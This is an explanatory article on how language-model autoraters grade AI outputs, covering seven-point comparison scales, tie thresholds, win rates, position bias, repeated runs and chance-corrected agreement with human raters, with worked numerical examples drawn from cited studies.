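# Reliability of model-based autoraters against human judgements: seven-point scales, tie thresholds and win rates

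## What an autorater is and how its scores become a win rate

An autorater is a language model that grades the outputs of AI systems in place of human raters. Many researchers call it a large language model (LLM) judge. It receives a prompt, one or two outputs and grading instructions, and it returns a score, often with a written reason. To find out which of two systems is better, evaluators collect many such scores and condense them into a win rate, which is usually the only one of these numbers that readers of a model announcement see. The win rate is roughly the share of prompts on which one system's output beats the other's.

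The main reason to use an autorater is to save time and money. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested models from several companies on real professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The results use nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for every model. The researchers also trained an autorater to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. Its agreement with the experts was 66%, compared with 71% between experts, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of the two raters says tie. The researchers still recommend human experts and do not consider the autorater a full substitute.

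A common compromise is to use both human raters and an autorater. In *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Li, Sigler and Xue (2024) advise evaluators to have people label a small sample, check and adjust the autorater against those labels, and then use it to grade the rest.

Autoraters became standard practice after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, voted on pairs of answers to them. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. On first-turn MT-Bench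 questions the figure was 85%, but leaving out tied votes had removed more than a third of the data. When the researchers included ties, and counted GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts as ties too, agreement was 66%, against 63% between people. Part of the drop occurs because random guesses match half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. Later work has tested newer models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 autoraters and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

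### Pointwise grading, pairwise grading and the seven-point scale

In pointwise grading, the autorater scores one output on its own. In pairwise grading, it compares two outputs for the same prompt and returns a preference.

Pointwise grading works well when someone can write down in advance what a good output contains. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks with drawings, scans and maps. Each task has about 71 criteria on average, and each criterion states the value or property the grader should find. An autorater built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna inspects the finished files and marks each criterion pass or fail. In a check on 50 tasks, it agreed with experts on 96.2% of these verdicts.

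That looks far better than the 66% in GDPval, and the newer model may explain some of the gap. But agreement between human experts differed just as much, at 99.8% on the MKA verdicts and only 71% in GDPval. There is little room for opinion about whether a spreadsheet contains a stated total, but choosing the better of two whole reports means weighing accuracy against structure, style and relevance, which competent people do differently. An agreement figure therefore means little without the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another on the same items.

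Pairwise grading takes much more work as systems are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Pointwise scores avoid this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores can miss small differences between two outputs and are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

In the simplest pairwise comparison, the rater answers A, B or tie. The seven-point comparison scale also records how large the difference is, and each answer has a signed score, s, which is positive when A is better.

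| Answer | Signed score (s) |
|---|---|
| A much better | +3 |
| A better | +2 |
| A slightly better | +1 |
| About the same | 0 |
| B slightly better | −1 |
| B better | −2 |
| B much better | −3 |

The scale originated outside AI. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends the same seven grades, from "much worse" at −3 to "much better" at 3, for viewers who compare two television pictures. Datasets differ on which response a positive score favours. In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, an open dataset with 40,476 human comparisons of AI responses, a negative score means that the first response is better. An analyst who merges such data with scores on the scale above without flipping the sign will count the dataset's wins as losses.

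The scores are ordinal, which means they have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. For example, the step from "slightly better" (+1) to "better" (+2) may not be the same size as the step from "about the same" (0) to "slightly better". Averaging the raw scores assumes that all steps are equal. Two raters may also use the same labels differently. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) cites evidence that autoraters often compress their scores into a narrower range than people do, or shift them up or down. It recommends preferences between two outputs as a more robust measure, because they depend on the order of the scores and not on their size.

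This is a good reason to reduce the seven scores to three outcomes (win, tie or loss). The reduction does not remove the problem at the middle of the scale, where an autorater with a narrow range will produce more near-zero scores than a person would. A comparison is a tie when its score is so close to zero that the evaluator names no winner. The half-tie win rate is the number of wins plus half the number of ties, divided by the number of comparisons.

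### One comparison from prompt to published claim

One example NVIDIA publishes with its dataset is a request for a JavaScript program that scrambles a line of text. The program should reverse the order of the words, reverse the letters inside each word, and then insert the word's first letter between each pair of letters. Output A attempts all three steps, while Output B omits the insertion.

The evaluator chooses the prompt and the two systems before anyone grades this pair, and both choices affect the result. Li and colleagues caution that prompts from public benchmarks may not resemble those a product receives in use, and they advise evaluators to build their own set. The choice of opponent matters as much, because a win rate only measures a system relative to its opponent. In GDPval the opponent was a human professional, while in many product tests it is last month's version of the same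 model.

Three human annotators graded the JavaScript pair. With the sign flipped to match the table above, their scores were +1 (A is slightly better), +3 (A is much better) and +2. The dataset records the average, +2. An autorater would return the same kind of number, and the evaluator has to decide what instructions it receives, how many times it grades each pair and which output comes first. The order can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of very similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Their remedy was to run both orders and record a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted.

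Ties of that sort come from inconsistency, but in the data they look the same as ties between equally good outputs. Averaging can also create ties. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's annotators could choose one of six graded answers or declare neither response valid, but could not answer "about the same". A zero in the finished dataset arises when annotators lean in opposite directions and their average rounds to zero. The evaluator therefore also decides whether raters can call a tie, and anyone who reuses a dataset needs to know what its makers decided.

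The evaluator then sets the tie threshold, t, which is the largest absolute score that still counts as a tie. A wins if s is above t and loses if s is below −t. With t at 0, all three annotators' scores for the JavaScript pair are wins for A. With t at 1, the score of +1 becomes a tie and the other two remain wins. With t at 2, the recorded average of +2 also becomes a tie, even though the programs are unchanged.

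Evidence can be used to set a tie threshold. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. An automated judge scores each submission, and the difference between two scores is the margin of victory. About 30% of the 4,270 human annotations expressed no decisive preference, but the judge almost never gave both submissions exactly the same score. Where people did choose a side, the judge agreed with them in 87.0% of cases when the margin was above ten points, but only about half the time, close to chance, when it was below two. *ReFigBench* therefore treats margins under two points as ties.

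If t is 0 or 1, the recorded score for the JavaScript pair counts as a win for A, which is added to the results of the other comparisons. Suppose that A has 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses over 100 prompts. The half-tie win rate counts each tie as half a win, so it is (40 + 15) / 100, or 55%. Other win rates could give ties a different weight.

Last, someone summarizes the result for the public. The 100 comparisons above could be reported as "A wins 55% of the time, counting ties as half", "A is better on 40% of prompts" or "A is as good or better on 70%". All three are true, but readers will form quite different pictures depending on which one they see. Published claims vary in which kind of figure they use. Patwardhan and colleagues reported that experts graded 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, as better than or as good as the human professional's. That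 is a win-or-tie rate, which counts each tie in full. The half-tie win rate for the same grades would be lower by half the share of ties.

### Three separate questions

An evaluation of this kind can fail in three places, and good evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

To check whether an autorater agrees with people on single comparisons, evaluators have both grade the same items, then compare the agreement between them with the human ceiling. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (2026), three experts graded records of an AI agent's work as good, partial or poor. Their agreement was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two raters. With the autorater added as a fourth rater, it was 0.57. This suggests that the autorater agreed with the experts about as well as another expert would have, though an alpha of 0.56 also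 means that the experts often disagreed with each other.

A win rate is a kind of average, so an autorater's errors cancel out when they go in opposite directions and add up when they go in the same direction. In the Google Earth study, which used scores from 0 to 1 instead of wins and losses, the autorater's score differed from the experts' average by 0.20 per item, but the differences fell about equally on both sides and came to only +0.01 overall. By contrast, if an autorater matches people on 90 comparisons out of 100 and turns the other 10 from losses into wins, its win rate is 10 points too high. More comparisons will not help, because the same error recurs in the new ones. Such one-sided errors may also occur in practice. GDPval's autorater, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts when it graded the output of OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this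 to earlier findings that models often favour their own responses.

Even if every rater were perfect, a win rate might not support the claim based on it. A half-tie win rate of 50% can come from 100 ties, where the two systems produced work of much the same quality on every prompt, or from 50 wins and 50 losses, where each system did worse than the other on half of the prompts, perhaps much worse. A company that wants to replace an expensive model with a cheap one could justifiably tell customers that the quality is comparable if the result was 100 ties. If it was 50 wins and 50 losses, half of the prompts would get a worse answer than before.

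## Designing the seven-point comparison and reading the autorater's score

An evaluator can obtain each signed score by showing the autorater both outputs and asking for a single answer from −3 to +3, or by having it score each output separately from 1 to 7 and then subtracting B's score from A's. This choice partly determines whether a 50% win rate comes from ties or from an even split of wins and losses.

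### Comparing directly or subtracting two scores

Subtracting one pointwise score from another gives a result from −6 to +6, but most differences are close to zero because good outputs cluster at the top of the scale. The wider range therefore adds less detail over a direct comparison than it seems to. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models' answers to MT-Bench questions an average score of 9.58 out of 10. If A and B both score 7 out of 7, the difference is 0 even when A is clearly better, because A cannot score any higher.

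Subtracting one score from another also combines their random errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models scored the same responses 50 times each. Scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If the errors are independent, the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. The responses were of similar quality, and their average scores were only 0.19 points apart with one autorater and 0.36 with the other, so the difference between two single scores would mostly be noise.

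Direct comparison also has drawbacks. Each added system means extra work, and the score doesn't show the level of quality, so a +1 could describe two excellent reports or two useless ones. The autorater may also favour whichever output comes first, which cannot happen when it sees only one.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how much information pointwise scores can lose. The main test used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and it gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. The reference scores supplied with the data tied on only 16% of pairs. Selecting a response for each prompt by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have produced.

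Correlating scores across all responses, a common check on autoraters, would have missed the problem. GPT-5's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from differences between prompts, since some prompts had weaker responses from every system. A signed score depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare, and among those the correlation was 0.27.

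Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of responses directly, answering A, B or tie. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the pointwise scores were equal although the reference scores favoured one response. Direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish between many responses to which it had given equal pointwise scores.

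The size of the gain depends on the test. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which raised the overall figures. Direct comparison did worse than pointwise scoring in a stricter test that compared all four responses to a prompt in pairs and accounted for the cost.

Fewer ties are an improvement only when the responses really differ in quality. In Yagubyan's data, the average pointwise scores of the two sets of responses did not differ significantly, yet the autoraters usually picked a winner when they compared the responses directly. On many questions, the winner changed between runs. Landesberg's 78.5% comes from pairs in which the reference scores favoured one response, so it does not show what GPT-5 does when two responses are equally good. An evaluation that aims to show comparable quality may contain many equally good pairs.

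The two methods also contradict each other often enough that an evaluator should not mix them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted a conflict whenever subtraction and direct comparison gave different results among win, tie and loss. With pointwise scores from 1 to 5, the methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs when the autorater was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and on 28.0% when it was GPT-4o. Win rates from the two methods are therefore not comparable, and a tie threshold of 1 does not mean the same thing on both scales.

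Subtraction's weaknesses matter less when ranking many systems. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 systems with a range of autoraters and checked the results against Chatbot Arena's ranking. For the same number of calls to the autorater, pointwise scoring did slightly better than pairwise grading when the autorater was strong and much worse when it was weak. A ranking can average hundreds of scores for each system, so equal scores on a single prompt do little harm. A win rate depends on the result for each prompt, and that is a good reason to ask for the comparison directly.

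### How many points the scale needs

The seven-point scale comes from comparing television pictures, which is no evidence that seven is the right number of points for a language model. Extra points help only if the autorater uses them, and GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 whole numbers available. When Landesberg rounded its scores to a 20-step scale, the results hardly changed.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three pointwise scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models graded 150 items from six benchmarks, and the students graded every item on all three scales. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one set is consistently higher than the other,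 even if both rank the items in the same order.

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The researchers suggest that the range of numbers affects where people and models place their scores, but the experiment did not test this. The 0–100 scale beat 0–10, so shorter scales were not always better. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-Bench, for example, agreement was highest on 0–10, at 0.570, compared with 0.517 on 0–5 and 0.470 on 0–100.

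Raters could give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 on the 0–5 scale, so the study tested the effect of the scale's range, not the number of possible answers. Its results still give evaluators a reason not to change scales partway through a project. When the researchers compared each model's scores across the three scales, the average intraclass correlation was 0.949 on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text, but only 0.740 on MT-Bench's open-ended questions.

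Evidence on pairwise scales is closer to the seven-point case. Gao and colleagues compared a plain win/lose question with a five-point question, whose answers ran from much better to much worse with a tie in the middle. They used two sets of test prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and estimated each system's strength from its wins and losses. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting rankings and Chatbot Arena's, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

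| Autorater | Prompts | Win/lose question | Five-point question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Arena-Hard | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Arena-Hard | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | AlpacaEval | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The five-point question did worse in five of these six cases, and the drop was largest for Llama. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more trouble following complex instructions. Besides having more points, the five-point question allowed ties, which the win/lose question did not. The ranking methods accept only wins and losses, so the researchers had to convert the five grades first, and some of the drop may come from that conversion.

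*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found a similar pattern on individual pairs. It used RewardBench, a dataset where the better response in each pair is already labelled. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was right 74.2% of the time with two possible answers, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. Because RewardBench contains no true ties, a scale with a middle answer is at a disadvantage.

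None of these studies tested a seven-point comparison. Li, Zhao and colleagues had raters score single outputs, and Gao and colleagues used scales of at most five points. Neither study shows whether seven points would work better or worse than five, or whether an autorater's ties on such a scale would match people's. The autoraters were also older models, and newer ones may handle a longer scale better.

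The main argument for a seven-point scale is that the evaluator can wait until grading is finished to decide how large a difference counts as a win. With a win/lose question, that threshold is implicit in the autorater's answer and can't be adjusted. However, the more complicated question may make even the direction of the preference less reliable. An evaluator can test for this by giving the autorater both questions on a sample of human-labelled pairs and comparing how often it picks the output people preferred under each.

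### Turning the autorater's answer into a number

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When it reaches the point where the score belongs, each of the seven answers has a probability. The simplest way to read the score is to take the most likely answer, which statisticians call the mode. Another is to take the mean, in which each answer counts in proportion to its probability:

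mean score = Σ k × p(k), for k from −3 to +3

Here p(k) is the probability of answer k. Suppose an autorater gives these probabilities for two pairs of outputs:

| Answer (k) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second pair | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The mean for the first pair is −0.10 − 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = +0.30, which leans towards A, and the mean for the second is −0.30, which leans towards B. The mode is 0 for both, so anyone who reads only the mode will record both pairs as ties.

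Some of the probability usually goes to tokens that are not scores, so the evaluator should divide each p(k) by the total for the seven answers. It also helps to label the answers with single letters, such as A to G, because many models split "−2" into a minus sign and a digit.

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the mean with the mode for four autoraters on RewardBench and on the MT-Bench pairs where human raters were unanimous. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, but the gains varied widely. Taking the mean raised the MT-Bench accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 51.5% to 73.5% when it reasoned first and then chose between two responses directly. For GPT-4o, the gain was largest when it scored each response on its own. When it did this on RewardBench without writing out its reasoning first, accuracy was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the mean. When it saw both responses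 and scored each of them, accuracy rose only from 87.4% to 87.6%.

For pointwise scores, most of the gain from using the mean came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely pointwise scores were equal on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean identified the better response 72% of the time. The scoring rule favoured the mean because a tie earned half a point and no pair was truly tied. In an evaluation where some outputs are equally good, the mean will still almost never be exactly 0, so the evaluator needs a tie threshold to decide which small means count as ties.

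The mean also treats the steps of the scale as equal. If the autorater gives a probability of 0.6 to "B slightly better", 0.2 to "about the same" and 0.2 to "A much better", the mean is 0, although B is three times as likely as A to be the preferred output. Subtracting the total probability that B is better from the total probability that A is better gives −0.4 instead, and uses only the order of the answers. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried a similar rule on pointwise scores, and its accuracy with GPT-4o was 87.8%, compared with 88.0% for the mean.

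Token probabilities become much less informative when the autorater reasons before it answers. Its reasoning has usually settled on one side by the time it writes the score, so the probabilities reflect how well each score fits that reasoning and don't show that another attempt might have reached the other side. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench responses, the standard deviation of its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. At 0.002, the mean and the mode are practically the same.

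Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when autoraters gave scores, the mean was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But turning reasoning off does not always help. When small models had to choose directly between two responses, most did better with reasoning, and Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it.

The better way to see a reasoning autorater's uncertainty is to run it several times and average the scores. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) take repeated samples for this reason in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, and they warn against reducing the samples to a majority vote, which treats 5 to 4 the same as 9 to 0. Averaging samples of +1 or −1 keeps the difference, giving +0.11 for the first result and +1 for the second.

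The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of responses, and they scored errors so that choosing the wrong winner counted twice as much as confusing a win with a tie. On a test of factual accuracy, the average error of a majority vote rose from 0.615 with four samples to 0.647 with twelve. The researchers also fitted a method to a small labelled sample, using the full counts of wins, ties and losses, and its error fell from 0.487 to 0.451. This shows that a majority vote wastes information, but the researchers did not test a plain average, so the result does not show how much of that information a plain average would recover.

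Reading the probabilities can also reduce conflicts between pointwise scores and direct comparisons. In the TrustJudge method, the autorater scores each response out of 100, and the mean of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, is converted to the original five-point range. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Part of the reduction occurs because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means are rarely equal. The result shows better consistency between the two methods, but not necessarily better agreement with people.

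### Grading both orders

Position bias affects direct comparisons no matter how the evaluator reads the score. Evaluators usually correct for it by grading each pair twice, once with A first and once with B first. If a positive score always favours the output shown first, the evaluator flips the sign of the second score so that a positive score favours A in both, then averages the two.

| Score with A first | Score with B first | Second score after flipping | Average |
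|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| +2 | −1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The average of two scores ends in .5 when they differ by an odd number, so averaging gives the seven-point scale 13 possible values. The tie threshold determines whether an average of half a point counts as a win or a tie.

Averaging the scores from both presentation orders removes a constant position bias. Suppose A's real advantage over B is q and the autorater adds b points to whichever output comes first. The score is q + b with A first and −q + b with B first. Reversing the sign of the second score gives q − b, and the average of q + b and q − b is q.

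This fails when the bias pushes scores past the end of the scale. If q is 1 and b is 4, the two scores should be 5 and 3, but the scale stops at 3. Both runs return +3, the average is 0, and A's advantage is lost. The average is then the same as for a genuine tie, as the last two rows of the table show. Evaluators should therefore keep both original scores and report how often they point in opposite directions.

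False zeros pull a win rate that counts ties as half a win towards 50%. Suppose A is better on 70 prompts out of 100 and B on the other 30, but on 40% of each group the autorater prefers whichever output comes first. Averaging the scores over both orders then gives 42 wins, 18 losses and 40 ties, for a win rate of 62% instead of 70%. This makes the weaker system look closer to the stronger one than it is, which favours claims that the two are comparable in quality.

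The seven-point scale can preserve some preferences that a win/lose question would lose. Suppose an autorater scores the first output +2 when A is first and +1 when B is first. It favours the first output both times, but favours A more strongly, so the average is +0.5 in A's favour. A win/lose question would give one win each. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this difference in strength is informative. With Llama-3.1-8B and a three-answer scale, accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely answer in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before taking the most likely answer. When they used the mean score instead of the most likely answer, accuracy was 73.2% with either method.

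TrustJudge uses the same idea. It adds the probabilities of win, tie and loss from the two orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total, instead of recording every disagreement as a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced the share of five-response groups containing a logical contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4%. A contradiction occurs, for example, when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

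Position bias depends on the model and the question asked. Dadkhahi and colleagues showed four autoraters 336 pairs of translations that human raters had called ties, in both orders. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name a winner, it chose the first translation 385 times and the second 287 times, a gap of about 15% of all verdicts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B favoured the second translation by 8%, and the other two models had almost no bias. When the researchers allowed ties, Gemini chose the first translation 220 times, the second 199 times and a tie 253 times, so the gap fell to 3% of all verdicts, or 5% of those that named a winner. The smaller gap supports keeping a middle answer on the scale.

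Verdicts that change with the order of the outputs are also poor evidence about which output is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four autoraters agreed with the reference answers of JudgeBench, a test set for autoraters, on 60–69% of the pairs where both orders gave the same winner. On pairs where the winner changed, the verdict from the first order was right only 47–51% of the time, which is about chance. Counting such pairs as ties therefore discards little information. Consistent verdicts were still wrong on 31–40% of pairs.

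Grading both orders doubles the number of calls. The evaluator can instead grade each pair once, putting each system first on a random half of the prompts. Neither system then benefits from its position overall, but individual scores remain biased, and the evaluator cannot tell which ones. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained a simple classifier on an autorater's internal activations to predict, from a single run, whether reversing the order would change the verdict. The classifier did better than predictions based only on the autorater's visible output, but it requires access to the model's internals.

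### Running the same comparison again

Even with the order fixed, an autorater may score the same pair differently the next time. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely one. Yagubyan measured the effect on 29 questions, each with two good responses. Two autoraters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. These differences were concentrated in a minority of questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one autorater and 6% for the other, while the highest was 56%.

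These figures probably overstate the randomness, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs. An autorater that always chose the first response would have no randomness, yet its choice would appear to change about half the time. The test was also small, and Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

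Ayyagari's study separates the two effects better, because the order was the same in every run. Four autoraters each compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer, repeating every comparison ten times at temperature 0, and Ayyagari measured how often two runs gave different verdicts. On the Arena-Hard prompts the rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached almost 10% on one of the benchmarks. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. One possible cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that servers process many requests together, and this can change how rounding errors accumulate. When two possible outputs are almost equally likely, that could change which one the autorater gives.

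The two studies' flip rates are not directly comparable. If an autorater chooses A in 43 of 50 runs and B in the other 7, Yagubyan's measure gives 14%, the share of runs in the minority. Ayyagari's measure gives about 25%, the chance that two runs picked at random disagree. Anyone who reports a flip rate should state which measure they used.

Repeating a comparison makes its verdict more stable, but the benefit varies widely between questions. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. Three runs were enough for the more stable questions, but 50 were too few for the less stable ones. Repeating a comparison with the responses in the same order doesn't reduce position bias, so half the runs should use each order, as Dadkhahi and colleagues do.

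Missing verdicts can cause as much trouble as unstable ones. In an early test, Ayyagari could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini's responses, mostly because they hit the length limit first. Requiring a fixed output format, with an explanation followed by a verdict, almost eliminated the problem. A seven-point evaluation needs the same precaution, since software that records a missing score as 0 will create ties that no autorater gave.

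Random changes between runs affect the win rate less than they affect single comparisons, because many of them cancel out. Across ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the ten models switched between beating the reference and losing to it. The Claude Sonnet autoraters were less stable, and the models in their top three or top five changed between about half of the pairs of runs. Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were too small to be statistically reliable. Ayyagari traced this mainly to the limited number of prompts, which repeated grading cannot fix. After grading both orders, an evaluator will usually learn more by spending the rest of the budget on new prompts than on further repeats.

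## Measuring agreement with human raters

Suppose a person labels 100 comparisons and finds 40 wins for A, 30 ties and 30 losses, and an autorater labels the same 100. Counting how often each combination of labels occurs gives a table that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| Human label | Autorater: win | Autorater: tie | Autorater: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 30 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
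| Tie | 14 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
| Loss | 5 | 4 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 49 | 15 | 36 | 100 |

Agreement on these comparisons is 57%, 73.5% or 84%, depending on how the evaluator treats ties. Two common statistics that correct for chance give 0.34 and 0.52. All five figures are correct, but they measure different things.

### Three ways to count agreement

Exact agreement is the share of comparisons on which the autorater and the human rater give the same label. Here it is (30 + 6 + 21) / 100, or 57%.

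Leaving out every comparison that either rater called a tie raises the agreement rate. Of the remaining 30 + 5 + 5 + 21 = 61 comparisons, the raters name the same winner on 51, or 84%. This figure measures agreement only when both raters see a winner. It excludes 39 comparisons, including 24 where the person saw a tie and the autorater named a winner.

Not all published figures "without ties" follow this rule. Norman and colleagues excluded only the comparisons that people had called ties, so if a person chose a winner and the autorater called a tie, that still counted as an error. Applied to the table above, their rule gives 51 / 70, or 73%.

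Graded agreement, the half-credit measure from GDPval, keeps every comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each label as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If H is the human score and A is the autorater's score, then:

graded agreement = mean of 1 − |H − A|

Under graded agreement, a comparison scores 1 if the two labels are identical, 0.5 if one is a tie and the other names a winner, and 0 if they name opposite winners. In the table, 57 comparisons score 1, 33 score 0.5 and 10 score 0, so graded agreement is (57 + 16.5) / 100, or 73.5%. This average reflects how close the labels are, assuming that confusing a tie with a win is half as bad as naming the wrong winner.

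This measure is weak because it always gives a tie at least half credit. A rater who called every comparison a tie, without reading anything, would earn 30 points on the human ties and 35 on the other 70 comparisons, for a score of 65%, only 8.5 percentage points below the autorater. In general, such a rater scores 50% plus half the share of human ties. The GDPval figures of 66% for the autorater and 71% for experts should therefore be compared with a baseline of at least 50%, and evaluators who report graded agreement should also report the always-tie score.

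### Correcting for chance

The formula for Cohen's kappa is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same totals but assigned the labels at random. The person says win 40% of the time and the autorater 49%, so both would say win on 0.40 × 0.49 = 19.6% of comparisons. Adding the same products for ties (0.30 × 0.15) and losses (0.30 × 0.36) gives 34.9%. With observed agreement of 0.57, kappa is (0.57 − 0.349) / (1 − 0.349), or 0.34, so agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. A rater who always says tie gets a kappa of 0.

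Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also reports a weighted version for ordered labels, because confusing neighbouring labels is less serious than confusing opposite ones. In quadratic-weighted kappa, the penalty grows with the square of the distance. If naming the wrong winner costs 1, confusing a tie with a winner costs a quarter. The calculation has three steps:

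- Observed penalty: (33 × 0.25 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.1825.
- Penalty expected by chance: (36 × 0.25 + 29.1 × 1) / 100 = 0.381.
- Weighted kappa: 1 − 0.1825 / 0.381 = 0.52.

Weighted kappa measures the share of the penalty expected by chance that the autorater avoids, when picking the wrong winner counts four times as much as mistaking a tie for a win or a win for a tie. It is higher than unweighted kappa here because most of the autorater's disagreements with human raters involve ties.

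If confusing a tie with a win or loss counts as half of a full disagreement instead of a quarter, weighted kappa is 0.44. Graded agreement uses the same weights, so 0.44 is the 73.5% figure corrected for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues set aside kappa and similar statistics as less directly applicable because their graders' scores are ordered. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores, and it would have removed the advantage of always choosing a tie.

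Chance explains only part of the gap between the 84% agreement on winners and the kappa of 0.34. Kappa is 0.66 on the 61 comparisons where both raters name a winner, and including ties lowers it to 0.34. Ties probably also contribute to the gap Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, where 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Their percentage leaves out human ties, but their kappa appears to include them. With two equally common labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A balanced mix of labels minimises chance agreement when raters use the labels at similar rates, although Norman and colleagues say it raises chance agreement and attribute the gap to it.

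Krippendorff's alpha can handle items that some raters skipped. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, define it as 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement within items to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. For the table above, alpha is 0.33, almost the same as kappa. Fleiss's kappa is another statistic for more than two raters.

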